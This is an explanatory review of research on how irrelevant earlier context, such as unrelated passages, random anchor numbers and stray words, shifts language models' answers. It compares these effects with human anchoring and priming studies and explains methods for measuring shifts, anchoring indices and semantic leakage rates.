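# How Earlier Context Changes Language Models' Answers to Unrelated Questions

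## What does it mean for context to prime an unrelated answer?

A language model answers a question by continuing the text it is given, called its context. This can include instructions, earlier turns of a conversation, documents, and notes kept from past conversations. Much of that text may be unrelated to the question, but it can still change the answer. Psychologists call comparable effects in people priming, and researchers who study language models have adopted the term.

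Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) give a clear example in *Reading Too Much into Context*. An arts centre has eighty sets of greeting cards to fold and a new way of folding them, and the model must choose whether the centre should try the method on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. In some runs, the researchers placed a summary of an insurer's records before the question. It describes workshops, repair depots and farm processors where new procedures looked fine at first and then failed under repetition. The summary does not mention greeting cards, and it states that the records are not recommendations for any particular workplace. A second version describes the same sort of firms, but with procedures that kept working. Across 24 everyday choices built this way, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the less cautious option about 50% of the time with no passage, 0.5% after the accounts of failure, and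 67% after the accounts of success.

In this example, the prime is the insurer's summary, the earlier material whose influence is being tested. The target question is the card-folding question, and its wording never changes. The baseline is the 50%, and the shift is the change from it, a drop of about 50 percentage points after the accounts of failure.

### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole sequence so far it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

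P(t | x) = exp(ℓₜ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Here x is the entire context, ℓₜ is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In a chat, the software joins all the messages into one text, with markers for who wrote what, and each reply continues that text. A passage from twenty messages ago is therefore still an input, unless the software has cut it.

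*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" before it lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the odds of "Berlin" against any word whose logit is unchanged fall to about a third of their previous value. The printed answer may stay the same, because "Berlin" can lose that much and still rank first. If two answers started with equal logits, the same drop in one would put the other clearly ahead.

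The pick is usually random, so identical runs can end in different answers, and one changed answer proves very little. If a model is evenly split between two options, its rate over ten runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Researchers therefore compare rates over many runs:

shift = 100 × (rate with the prime − rate without it)

Researchers with access to the model's probabilities don't need to sample answers. They can compare the probability of each permitted answer directly, as Zheng and colleagues did in several experiments. Repeated sampling can't remove all the uncertainty. Each figure for GPT-5.6 Sol above is based on 2,880 choices, but the 95% confidence interval for the 50-point fall still runs from 34 to 65 points. This uncertainty comes from differences among the 24 tasks, so reducing it much would require more tasks.

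### Anchoring and priming in people

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25; the group that got 65 gave 45. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A number of this sort, shown before an estimate and carrying no information about the right value, is an anchor. The anchoring index expresses its pull as the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors:

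(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that estimates shifted by as much as the anchors differed. On this question, each extra point on the wheel went with roughly a third of a point in the estimate. Some work on quantities that span several orders of magnitude uses a logarithmic version. Because the index compares the two anchored groups only with each other, it can't show whether the 10 lowered estimates or the 65 raised them. That would require a third group with no wheel.

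The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same product written from 1 upwards gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to people working out the first few steps and then adjusting too little from the result.

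A less famous experiment in the same article is closer to the insurer's summary. Subjects judged the chance that a man was an engineer, knowing that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. When they had no other information, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. The same subjects also judged "Dick", whom a short sketch described as thirty, married, able and well liked, which fits either profession equally well. For Dick they answered 50% whichever group he came from, so the sketch made them disregard the proportions of engineers and lawyers even though it was no help in judging his profession.

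Semantic priming is when seeing a word helps people recognise related words faster. For example, people recognise "nurse" as a word sooner after "doctor" than after something unrelated. In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed people two strings of letters together and asked whether both were words. They answered about 85 milliseconds faster when the words were related. Social priming is the bolder idea that incidental cues change attitudes and behaviour. In one well-known experiment, people walked more slowly down the corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age.

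Some of these findings have replicated much better than others. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), the first "Many Labs" project, retested 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. All four of its anchoring questions produced the effect in every sample, with differences between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups of 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations. Two social-priming effects, of the American flag on conservatism and of banknotes on support for the social system, were practically zero. The anchors were figures clearly too high or too low for, say, the population of Chicago, so participants could have taken them as clumsy hints, unlike numbers from the spin of a wheel. The project is therefore strong evidence that anchoring is real, but weaker evidence that it works with numbers people know to be random.

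Semantic priming has also held up. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) found it in data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. The finding that old-age words make people walk more slowly did not hold up. In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) replaced the original stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors, doubled the sample to 120, and found no difference (6.27 seconds with the old-age words, 6.39 without). In a follow-up with 50 participants, they led half the experimenters to expect slow walking. The slowing returned, on the sensors as well, but only for those experimenters. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) gathered 70 close replications. Of the 18 that involved an original author, 12 succeeded, while none of the 52 by independent teams did. A 2023 meta-analysis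 of the wider literature by Dai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but it had to correct statistically for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and independent replications seem the safer guide.

The reputation of a human priming effect, which may be very good or very bad, is not evidence for aLanguage model result that shares its name. The two are also measured differently. Semantic priming in people changes response times by milliseconds and need not change their answers, while priming in a model changes the probability of the answer itself.

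### Which shifts count as faults

Another task that Zheng and colleagues used illustrates the distinctions. A shopper wants the cheapest charger that delivers at least 65 watts, has two ports and an Australian plug, and costs no more than A$60. Charger A delivers 65 watts for A$49 and charger B delivers 60 watts for A$44, so the answer is A. Now suppose some text comes before the question. A notice that the maker had corrected B's output to 65 watts would be relevant, and the model should switch to B. Reviews that praise B's neat packaging and courteous customer service are on the same subject as the question but give no reason to change the answer. A paragraph on bookbinding is completely unrelated.

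The shopper would want the model to change its answer after seeing the corrected wattage, so a test built on such context cannot separate good use of evidence from undue influence. The reviews and the bookbinding give the model no reason to change its answer, so the answer should stay the same. Context invariance means that the answer doesn't change when only irrelevant context does. If the answer does shift, that counts against the model, as an error when the question has a correct answer and as instability when it is a matter of preference.

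Kukreja and colleagues sort context more finely, and their running example puts figures on each sort.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Bearing on the answer | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | States it | +4.8 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Contradicts it | −2.6 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Same relation, another country | +1.8 |
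| "Computers are useful." | None | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | None | −2.3 |
| "Calculator." | None (a stray word) | −0.2 |

It is a single example, but the longer sentence about computers costs "Berlin" nearly as much as a flat falsehood about Germany does.

The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" helps the model by showing that the blank calls for a city. Priming of this kind is close to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its context. People rely on in-context learning whenever they paste in two or three worked cases to show what they want. But according to *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a true statement about another country can also make "Tokyo" more likely where the correct continuation is "Beijing". An earlier example may thus show the model what form the answer takes while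 also making a wrong answer more likely, which is a reason to track the probabilities of the right and wrong answers separately. Some researchers keep demonstrations out of their primes altogether. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), the prime is an ordinary sentence from the same passage as the target, containing a pronoun that should tell the model nothing about the one it has to interpret.

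Priming is different from what researchers call sycophancy, where a user gives an opinion on the question being asked and the model changes its answer to agree. The charger reviews contain no opinion on which charger this shopper should buy.

By these standards, the greeting-card case is debatable. According to the insurer's summary, new procedures often fail late in a run, which is weak evidence about new procedures in general, and losses were smaller where firms started small. A sensible person might therefore lean slightly more towards the ten-set trial. People also tend to mention things because they matter, so a model trained on human writing has some reason to treat whatever precedes a question as a hint. But neither point comes close to justifying a fall from 50% to 0.5% based on records with a disclaimer against applying them elsewhere. The charger case is a clearer test because the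 shopper stated which criteria matter. When Zheng and colleagues tested five models on such tasks, reviews of features outside the shopper's criteria moved all five towards the wrong product.

### The basic experiment

To test whether the packaging reviews affect the answer, a researcher keeps the wording of the charger question fixed and compares runs where the reviews come before it with baseline runs where nothing does. Every run starts in a fresh conversation, since otherwise each question would prime the next. The order of the options must also vary, because a model may favour whichever option is labelled (A). In the original order of the greeting-card task, (A) was the cautious choice, so a passage that only made the model pick (A) more often would have seemed to make it more cautious. Zheng and colleagues asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

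A baseline with no text before the question can't separate the effect of the reviews' content from the effect of adding text, which can also change the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital, with or without 128 tokens of biology prose in between. The prose made Pythia 2.8B 64 percentage points more likely to repeat the false statement and Ministral-3 3B 39 points less likely. When *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) put shuffled passages from books before test questions, the accuracy of most models stayed almost flat. The one apparent exception was a drop of about 10% for GPT-4o-mini, but with a wide spread. It is hard to predict how a given model will react to filler, so a careful study includes a neutral prime, a passage of the same length that favours no answer.

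Whether a study finds priming can depend on what it uses for comparison. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) tested whether a model that has just read a sentence like "she gave the book to the boy" uses the same structure in its next sentence, on another topic. All three models did so more often than they did with no context. When the comparison was a neutral sentence instead, the differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

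Zheng and colleagues had the same difficulty with real Reddit comments about working from home. Neutral text on the subject, such as definitions and schedules, raised the models' preference for remote work by about 8 points, though the confidence interval included zero. Measured from no context, a comment in favour of remote work shifted answers by about 20 points and one in favour of the office by about 8. Measured from the neutral text, the shifts were 12 and 16 points. The two sets of answers were 28 points apart either way. Comparing opposed primes directly gives a result that does not depend on the choice of baseline, and the anchoring index has the same advantage. But such a comparison does not show how far each prime moved the answer from where it would otherwise have been, so the better studies also report shifts from a baseline.

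## Do irrelevant numbers pull a model's estimates?

Irrelevant numbers strongly shift some models' estimates and barely affect others, even on the same questions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models fifty factual questions, each with a number (the anchor) that supposedly came from a random-number generator. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had an anchoring index of about 0.95, meaning its estimates moved apart almost as much as the anchors did. The index was about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI. Earlier studies disagree partly because they tested different models, but they also used different kinds of question and counted different things as anchoring.

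### Early tests on GPT models

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for anchoring in OpenAI's GPT-3. They expected the classic questions not to show it, because a model that has learned the number of countries in Africa will give that number whatever comes before the question. So they chose a quantity GPT-3 could only estimate, the length of a random string of symbols. Their prompt was two lines of computer code. In the first, they set an unused variable to the anchor, which was either between 10 and 29 or between 71 and 90. In the second, they asked for the length of a string of 40 to 60 symbols. They ran 840 queries, half with small anchors and half with large ones, and recorded GPT-3's most probable answer to each.

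The average estimate was 41.5 after small anchors and 41.3 after large ones, a difference well within chance. With two unused variables instead of one, the averages were 41.1 and 39.9. Two further versions used the lengths of other strings as anchors, shown as worked examples, and estimates were clearly lower after large anchors than after small ones. GPT-3's average estimate was 45.8 after one short example and 42.0 after one long example. Dividing that difference by the average gap of about 61 between small and large anchors gives an index of roughly −0.06, a slight contrast effect.

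This is weak evidence about ordinary prose, because an unused variable has no effect on the length of a string, and a model trained on a lot of code may have learned to disregard it. Recording only the most probable answer also hides smaller changes in the probabilities. Shaki and colleagues noted that they could not replicate the anchoring that Jones and Steinhardt had reported earlier.

Lou and Sun came to the opposite conclusion about newer models in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (released in 2024, published in a journal in 2026). According to Jhang, their main result was that the stronger GPT models remained anchored even when the prompt told them to ignore the hint. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hints included facts and experts' opinions. An expert's opinion is normally evidence, and a user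 may want the model to consider it. Lou and Sun's study therefore shows that capable models follow hints, which is different from following an irrelevant number, such as one from a wheel of fortune.

### Comparison questions and stray numbers

Huang and colleagues created SynAnchors, a larger set of 100 questions, to test two kinds of anchoring separately. Sixty of the questions use a two-step comparison, and the other forty test numbers that merely appear in the prompt.

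The two-step version follows the procedure of Tversky and Kahneman. In one item, the model must first say whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, answering only "Higher" or "Lower". Then, in the same conversation, it must estimate the number. The other version has no comparison. For example, the model reads in the prompt that a slot machine stopped on 114, and must then give the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

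For the two-step questions, the researchers collected 100 answers after a high anchor and 100 after a low one, and calculated the index from the two medians. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4, the low end of the 0.4 to 0.6 range they give for people. For stray numbers, they compared 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair given with the number and the other without it. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the answers changed by more than 20% on average.

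| Model | Type | Average index, two-step | Anchored, two-step | Anchored, stray number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Tiny | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tiny | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Small | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Small | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | Small | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Falcon3 7B | Small | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
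| GPT-4o-mini | Large | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Large | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Across both tests, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3 235B to about 61% for the smallest Qwen. Larger models were generally anchored less often, though Mistral 7B had the highest rate on the two-step questions. The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker than it first appears from the table, because DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 25% of all questions and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on 27%. DeepSeek-R1 had also drafted most of the candidate questions, which makes it an awkward model to test on them.

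All the models except the two tiny ones and Falcon3 were anchored less often by a stray number than by a comparison. This fits the idea that a model is more likely to use a number when the prompt connects it with the question. But the two columns measure different things. The two-step index is the gap between two anchored groups, while the stray-number test counts any change from the answer given without the number, even if the change is not towards 114.

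Random variation alone can produce such a change. Suppose a model doesn't know what a pelican weighs and answers 5 kg half the time and 7 kg half the time, with or without the slot machine. Two of its answers will differ by about 17% on average, close to the 20% threshold. The significance test should screen out most of these cases, but about one in twenty will still pass. Qwen3 235B was anchored by two of the forty stray numbers, which is about what chance would produce. The tiny models' rates of 61% and 68% are far too high to be explained by chance. But the sentence about the slot machine may have affected those models as much as the number in it did. A prompt with the sentence but no number would have separated the two effects.

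Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each question's index because some models' answers moved away from the anchor on a few questions. An answer that moved away by half the distance therefore counts as a pull of 0.5, and GPT-3's reversed result on string lengths would have counted as slight anchoring. They concluded that most models anchor at least as strongly as people. Their averages only partly support this, since five of the eleven are below 0.4 and only two are above 0.6.

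### The same number from a random or a reliable source

Jhang's experiment goes further by varying the number's supposed source. Jhang preregistered it, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan in October 2026, before collecting the main data. Thirty of the fifty questions came from SynAnchors, and Jhang wrote the other twenty. Every question had a high anchor of 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor of the true value divided by 1.5.

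The models answered each question once with no anchor. They also answered it after being told that an unrelated random-number generator had produced one of the two numbers and being asked whether the true value was higher or lower. In a third condition, the same two numbers served as informative anchors because they were said to come from a reliable reference source. Every answer came from a fresh conversation. Jhang repeated all this with a response format meant to reduce bias, but the results here are for direct answers.

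The questions cover quantities of very different sizes, so Jhang used a logarithmic anchoring index:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Take a true value of 100, which gives anchors of 150 and 66.7, and suppose the model's estimates are 120 and 100:

(ln 120 − ln 100) / (ln 150 − ln 66.7) ≈ 0.182 / 0.811 ≈ 0.22

The ordinary index would be 20 / 83.3, or 0.24. The two anchors are equally far from the truth on a log scale, because a log scale measures ratios. In ordinary units, 150 is 50 away and 66.7 is 33 away.

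Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 means that its typical estimate after the high number was about 2.15 times its typical estimate after the low one. The high number was 2.25 times the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, the typical estimates after the two numbers differed by about 3%. Jhang also describes the average indices of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as small.

This large difference has several possible causes. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, Jhang ran it with its reasoning mode off, and it probably knows fewer of the answers. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

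### What the model already knows

Two frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both settings), could answer too many of the ten pilot questions from memory, so Jhang downgraded these models' anchoring tests from confirmatory to descriptive. Huang and colleagues had tried to avoid questions that models could answer from memory, but they chose theirs in 2025 with older models.

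Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b were left with a formal test of whether the random numbers pulled their direct answers, and neither result was statistically significant. As Jhang points out, that does not show that there was no pull. An index of 0.05 would mean estimates about 4% apart, and a test with fifty questions and one answer per condition might well miss so small a difference. To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to set a limit in advance and find that the whole confidence interval is inside it. Jhang had named 0.10 as the smallest index worth caring about but did not run such a test.

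*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how much anchoring depends on a model's knowledge. It tested gpt-oss-120b on familiar general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities, with 150 to 160 items in each condition. The median index was exactly zero on the familiar questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented ones, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. Telling the model that this was an anchoring experiment did not weaken the effect. A researcher who used only one kind of question would wrongly conclude that gpt-oss-120b is either immune to anchoring or has no resistance to it.

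People behave differently, because an anchor moves them even when they partly know the answer. The human index in the same study is about 0.49. A model that ignored the anchor on half the questions and copied it on the other half would have an average close to that, even though it didn't behave like a person on any question. Averages like those for SynAnchors can therefore make a model look more human than it is, and it would help if studies reported how the index varies from question to question.

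A model's confidence can also affect how strongly an anchor pulls its estimate, separately from its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which traces the parts of a model that carry an anchor's influence, summarises Owusu and Feldman's (2026) finding that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate. Training after the initial text-prediction stage also affects susceptibility.

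The way a model turns scores (logits) into probabilities suggests that an anchor should change its answer more easily when it is less confident. If a model is choosing between two answers and an anchor raises the logit of the second by 1, a 95% probability for the first answer falls to about 87%, and the model will usually still give that answer. A 55% probability falls to about 31%, which makes the second answer more likely. The calculation is the same whether or not the first answer is correct.

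Answers that never change are weak evidence that an anchor has had no influence. In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, five models set a price after a low or a high number, with 20 runs for each. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar gave the same price in every run. The study reasonably treats this as evidence that anchoring depends on the model, but it used only one scenario, and repeated runs with identical answers add no information. The number may have changed the probabilities of other prices without making any of them the most likely. GPT-4o's index is also well below its average of 0.34 on the two-step questions in SynAnchors, so even one model's index depends heavily on the task.

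Researchers can avoid the problem by looking at the probabilities a model gives to different answers, as *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) did for six open models. The study used alternative questions and pairs of anchors so that a model could not simply repeat a famous experiment from its training data. Most effects were in the direction of the anchor, but their size varied a lot between models. Shaki and colleagues might have found a pull that GPT-3's top answer did not show if they had compared the probabilities of all the lengths it might have given, though nothing in their results suggests a large one.

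### Is it reasonable to follow the number?

People tend to mention things because they matter. This made the greeting-card case debatable, and it is also a good objection to calling anchoring a fault. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords probably considers 2,500 a sensible comparison, so a listener with no idea of the answer would do well to guess near it. This objection applies to the two-step questions in SynAnchors because the fjord question doesn't include any information about where the 2,500 came from.

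The objection is even stronger in a negotiation. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain over prices and instructed the sellers to use anchoring as a tactic. The tactic influenced the models much as it influences people, and reasoning models were less prone to it. But a buyer can learn something from a seller's price about which deals are possible, and a buyer who ignored it would bargain badly. A buyer can still give an opening offer too much weight, but to show this, researchers have to work out how much weight the offer deserved, which they can't do from the size of the shift alone.

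*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested how eight models graded work with and without information about a previous grading, including its score. Seven gave lower scores when they had this information. The prompts also contained other wording about the earlier grading, so the number alone may not explain the drop. A previous grade can be useful evidence of quality, but anyone who asks for a second, independent grade wants the first to have no influence, and for that purpose the shift is an error.

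Jhang's comparison is the best reply to the objection, because the number stays the same and only its source changes. A sensible reader who doesn't know the answer should give weight to a number from a reliable reference work and none to one from a random-number generator. Jhang measures the effect of the source by subtracting the index for the random source from the index for the reliable one. In the worked example, estimates of 120 and 100 after random numbers gave an index of 0.22. If the same model's estimates were 150 and 75 after the reliable source, the index for that source would be 0.85 and the difference would be 0.63.

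A difference near zero is harder to interpret because opposite behaviors can produce it. A model that can already answer correctly should ignore both sources, since both numbers are wrong by a factor of 1.5, and its two indices will be close to 0. If a model instead copies any number it is given, both indices will be close to 1. The difference is therefore informative only alongside the indices themselves. Jhang found no uniform pattern across the models.

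Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers answers the objection. The prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated generator, and the model's estimates still followed it almost completely. Neither politeness nor common sense about why people mention numbers can justify that. The objection remains hard to test for the frontier models, because we should expect a small index both from a model that rightly gives random numbers little weight and from one that can already answer the questions accurately.

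The design does not fully rule out this objection, because the supposedly random numbers were never more than a factor of 1.5 from the truth, or slightly more after rounding. A random generator would be unlikely to land so close, so a model with a rough idea of the answer might still treat the number as a clue. It would be useful to repeat the test with both plausible and obviously absurd numbers. Jhang describes AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, as making a similar distinction between plausible and irrelevant anchors, across several ways a number can enter the prompt.

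The quantities in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* are invented, so the model has no knowledge to weigh against the anchor, and repeating the only number available may be the best it can do. The paper acknowledges that it cannot distinguish bias from a rational use of the available information. It proposes using questions on which the model's knowledge varies by degrees, to test whether the anchor has less influence as knowledge increases.

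It is much harder to defend treating a dice roll as relevant information. Englich and colleagues found that experienced legal professionals adjusted their sentences towards random numbers, in one experiment after throwing the dice themselves. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapted the dice experiment for a decision model called Jev. The prompt stated that someone had tossed two dice, gave their sum, from 2 to 12, and then described a shoplifting case whose details never changed. The average sentence changed when the sum changed.

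## Do words, themes and examples spill into unrelated answers?

An unrelated word in a prompt can push an open-ended answer towards ideas associated with that word, which Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. When they gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". When a prompt described a man who likes koalas, a model named eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak, even when the prompt uses the idiom figuratively. In one prompt, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and hurt part of her body the next day. GPT-4o had to fill in the body part, and it chose her ankle.

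### Measuring semantic leakage

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts that each contain an unrelated concept, such as koalas. They matched each with a control prompt that leaves the concept out, in this case just "His favorite food is". The model completes both, and software then measures how close each completion is in meaning to the word "koalas". Suppose the control completion is "pizza". "Eucalyptus leaves" is closer to "koalas", so the pair scores 1. It would score 0 if the control completion were closer and 0.5 if the two were equally close. The leak rate is the average score, as a percentage:

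leak rate = 100 × (sum of scores) / (number of pairs)

Without leakage, both completions are equally likely to be the closer one, so the rate should be about 50%. The researchers ran 13 models at up to four levels of randomness, usually ten times per prompt, and measured closeness in three ways. These are the rates for eleven of the models.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
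|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3% | 68.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 64.9% | 72.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 72.6% | 71.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 75.4% | 66.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 65.9% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 78.1% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 68.1% | 75.2% |
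| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3% | 71.2% | 77.3% |

A rate of 77% overstates the share of answers that leaked, because many pairs would score 1 by luck. If a fraction s of the completions leak and the rest are toss-ups, the rate is 100s + 50(1 − s), so s = (rate − 50) / 50. For GPT-4o, s is 54%, 41% or 70%, depending on the measure of closeness. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models on the same measure, but they are a poor measure of how often a user would notice a leak. A completion that is barely closer to the concept also gets the same score as an obvious leak such as "eucalyptus leaves".

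Human judgments support the basic finding. Two annotators who did not know the study's purpose compared the completions of two models. Their judgments gave a leak rate of 67% for Llama 3 70B Instruct, slightly below the 71% to 77% measured by software. For GPT-4o, human judgments gave leak rates of 71% to 78% in Chinese, in Hebrew, and in prompts that switched from either language to English.

The chat and instruct versions of Llama, which had extra training to follow instructions, leaked more than the versions without it, though the difference was not significant for the 13B model. Gonen and colleagues suspect this is because the training rewards informative answers over generic ones, and leaked answers tend to be less generic. The Llama models also leaked most with randomness set to zero, when the program always picks the most probable token, so leaks often come from the most probable tokens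 rather than from random sampling.

Words in the prompt also influenced longer outputs. GPT-4o chose a seaside setting for a story about a child named Coral and gave a child named Melody a violin. When a user wanted a recipe for a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes, and for a white pan, chicken Alfredo.

### Does the word have to describe the person?

Liking koalas doesn't determine what a man eats, but a writer who had to continue that text might well invent a character to match. The model may likewise be inferring too much from a small clue about one person. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this explanation by giving the clue about someone else: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still had leak rates above 50%, and four leaked more when the names differed than when they matched. So the models can't just be inferring Michael's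 tastes from what the text says about him, though a reader could still assume that the two neighbouring sentences belong to the same story.

The same researchers then tested gender stereotypes, where spillover has more serious consequences. They compared "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with "Someone was walking down the street" and asked for the person's likely gender. They made such comparisons for 124 concepts that people associate with women or men. Concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14% to 35%, even though the person only passed by or otherwise encountered what was mentioned. Averaged over all the concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as when the person shopped at the store or took part in the activity.

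For four models without instruction training, Chen and colleagues also measured the probability that the next sentence would start with a word like "She" or "He". The odds of the stereotyped gender rose by a factor of about 1.9 when the person walked past the store and about 2.2 when the person shopped there. Women may be slightly more common outside a cosmetics store than on other streets, but walking past is probably much less informative about gender than buying something. Most tests of gender bias would miss this effect because they attach the stereotype to the person being described.

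### A secret word in a story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave newer models a word, such as "violin", and asked them to write a story. A second copy of the model then read two stories, each written after a different word was given, and had to pick the one that went with "violin". Random guessing would be right half the time. When the prompt said "Your word is" followed by the word, the second copy was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. This is weak evidence of leakage, because a word followed by a request for a story sounds like an instruction to use the word.

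The more telling version called the word a secret and told the model not to mention it or hint at it. No story contained the word, yet the guesser was right 78% to 79% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2, and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One story whose secret word was "violin" describes a slender stringed instrument and its bow. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 42% of the time, significantly less than chance. With a stronger instruction to avoid all associated themes, the guesser was right less than half the time for all seven models tested, and the difference from chance was significant for all but DeepSeek. The other six models' stories strayed so far from the secret word that the guesser tended to pick the other word. For example, when Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car.

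Short jokes showed no leakage. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. A stock joke involves hardly any choices between almost equally likely continuations, whereas a story involves hundreds, and a small influence can change which continuation the model picks.

It is less clear whether larger models leak more. Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the guesser was right 84% of the time for the 70-billion model. But *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025), which used Gonen and colleagues' method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports leak rates of 75% and 79% for a 1.5-billion model. That method uses a short completion straight after the word, where leakage is much more likely than in Holtzman and West's 450-word stories. In Holtzman and West's standard set-up, each model also guesses from its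 own stories, so the small models may have written revealing stories and then missed the clues.

### Priming with pairs of words

The studies of leakage use prompts invented to provoke it. Two other studies use word pairs from the Semantic Priming Project, a database of pairs that psychologists had already tested on people.

Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether a sequence of letters could form a word, much as in Meyer and Schvaneveldt's experiment. A model's response time doesn't depend on the meaning of the text, so they measured the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters of the target word because GPT-3 would otherwise have been almost certain every time. Before the target came a prime, a word either related or unrelated to it. The prime appeared in a sentence stating that it was a word, as the answer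 to an earlier question asking for any word, or on its own.

| Form of the prime | Letters in target | After an unrelated word | After a related word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 4 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Sentence | 5 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Sentence | 6 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Earlier answer | 4 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Earlier answer | 5 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Earlier answer | 6 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| On its own | 4 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
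| On its own | 5 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| On its own | 6 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The sentence had a large effect and the earlier answer had a smaller one. A related word on its own had no effect or, for four-letter targets, slightly lowered GPT-3's confidence. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the model gives more weight to a prime when the prompt presents it as a word, because that connects it to the question.

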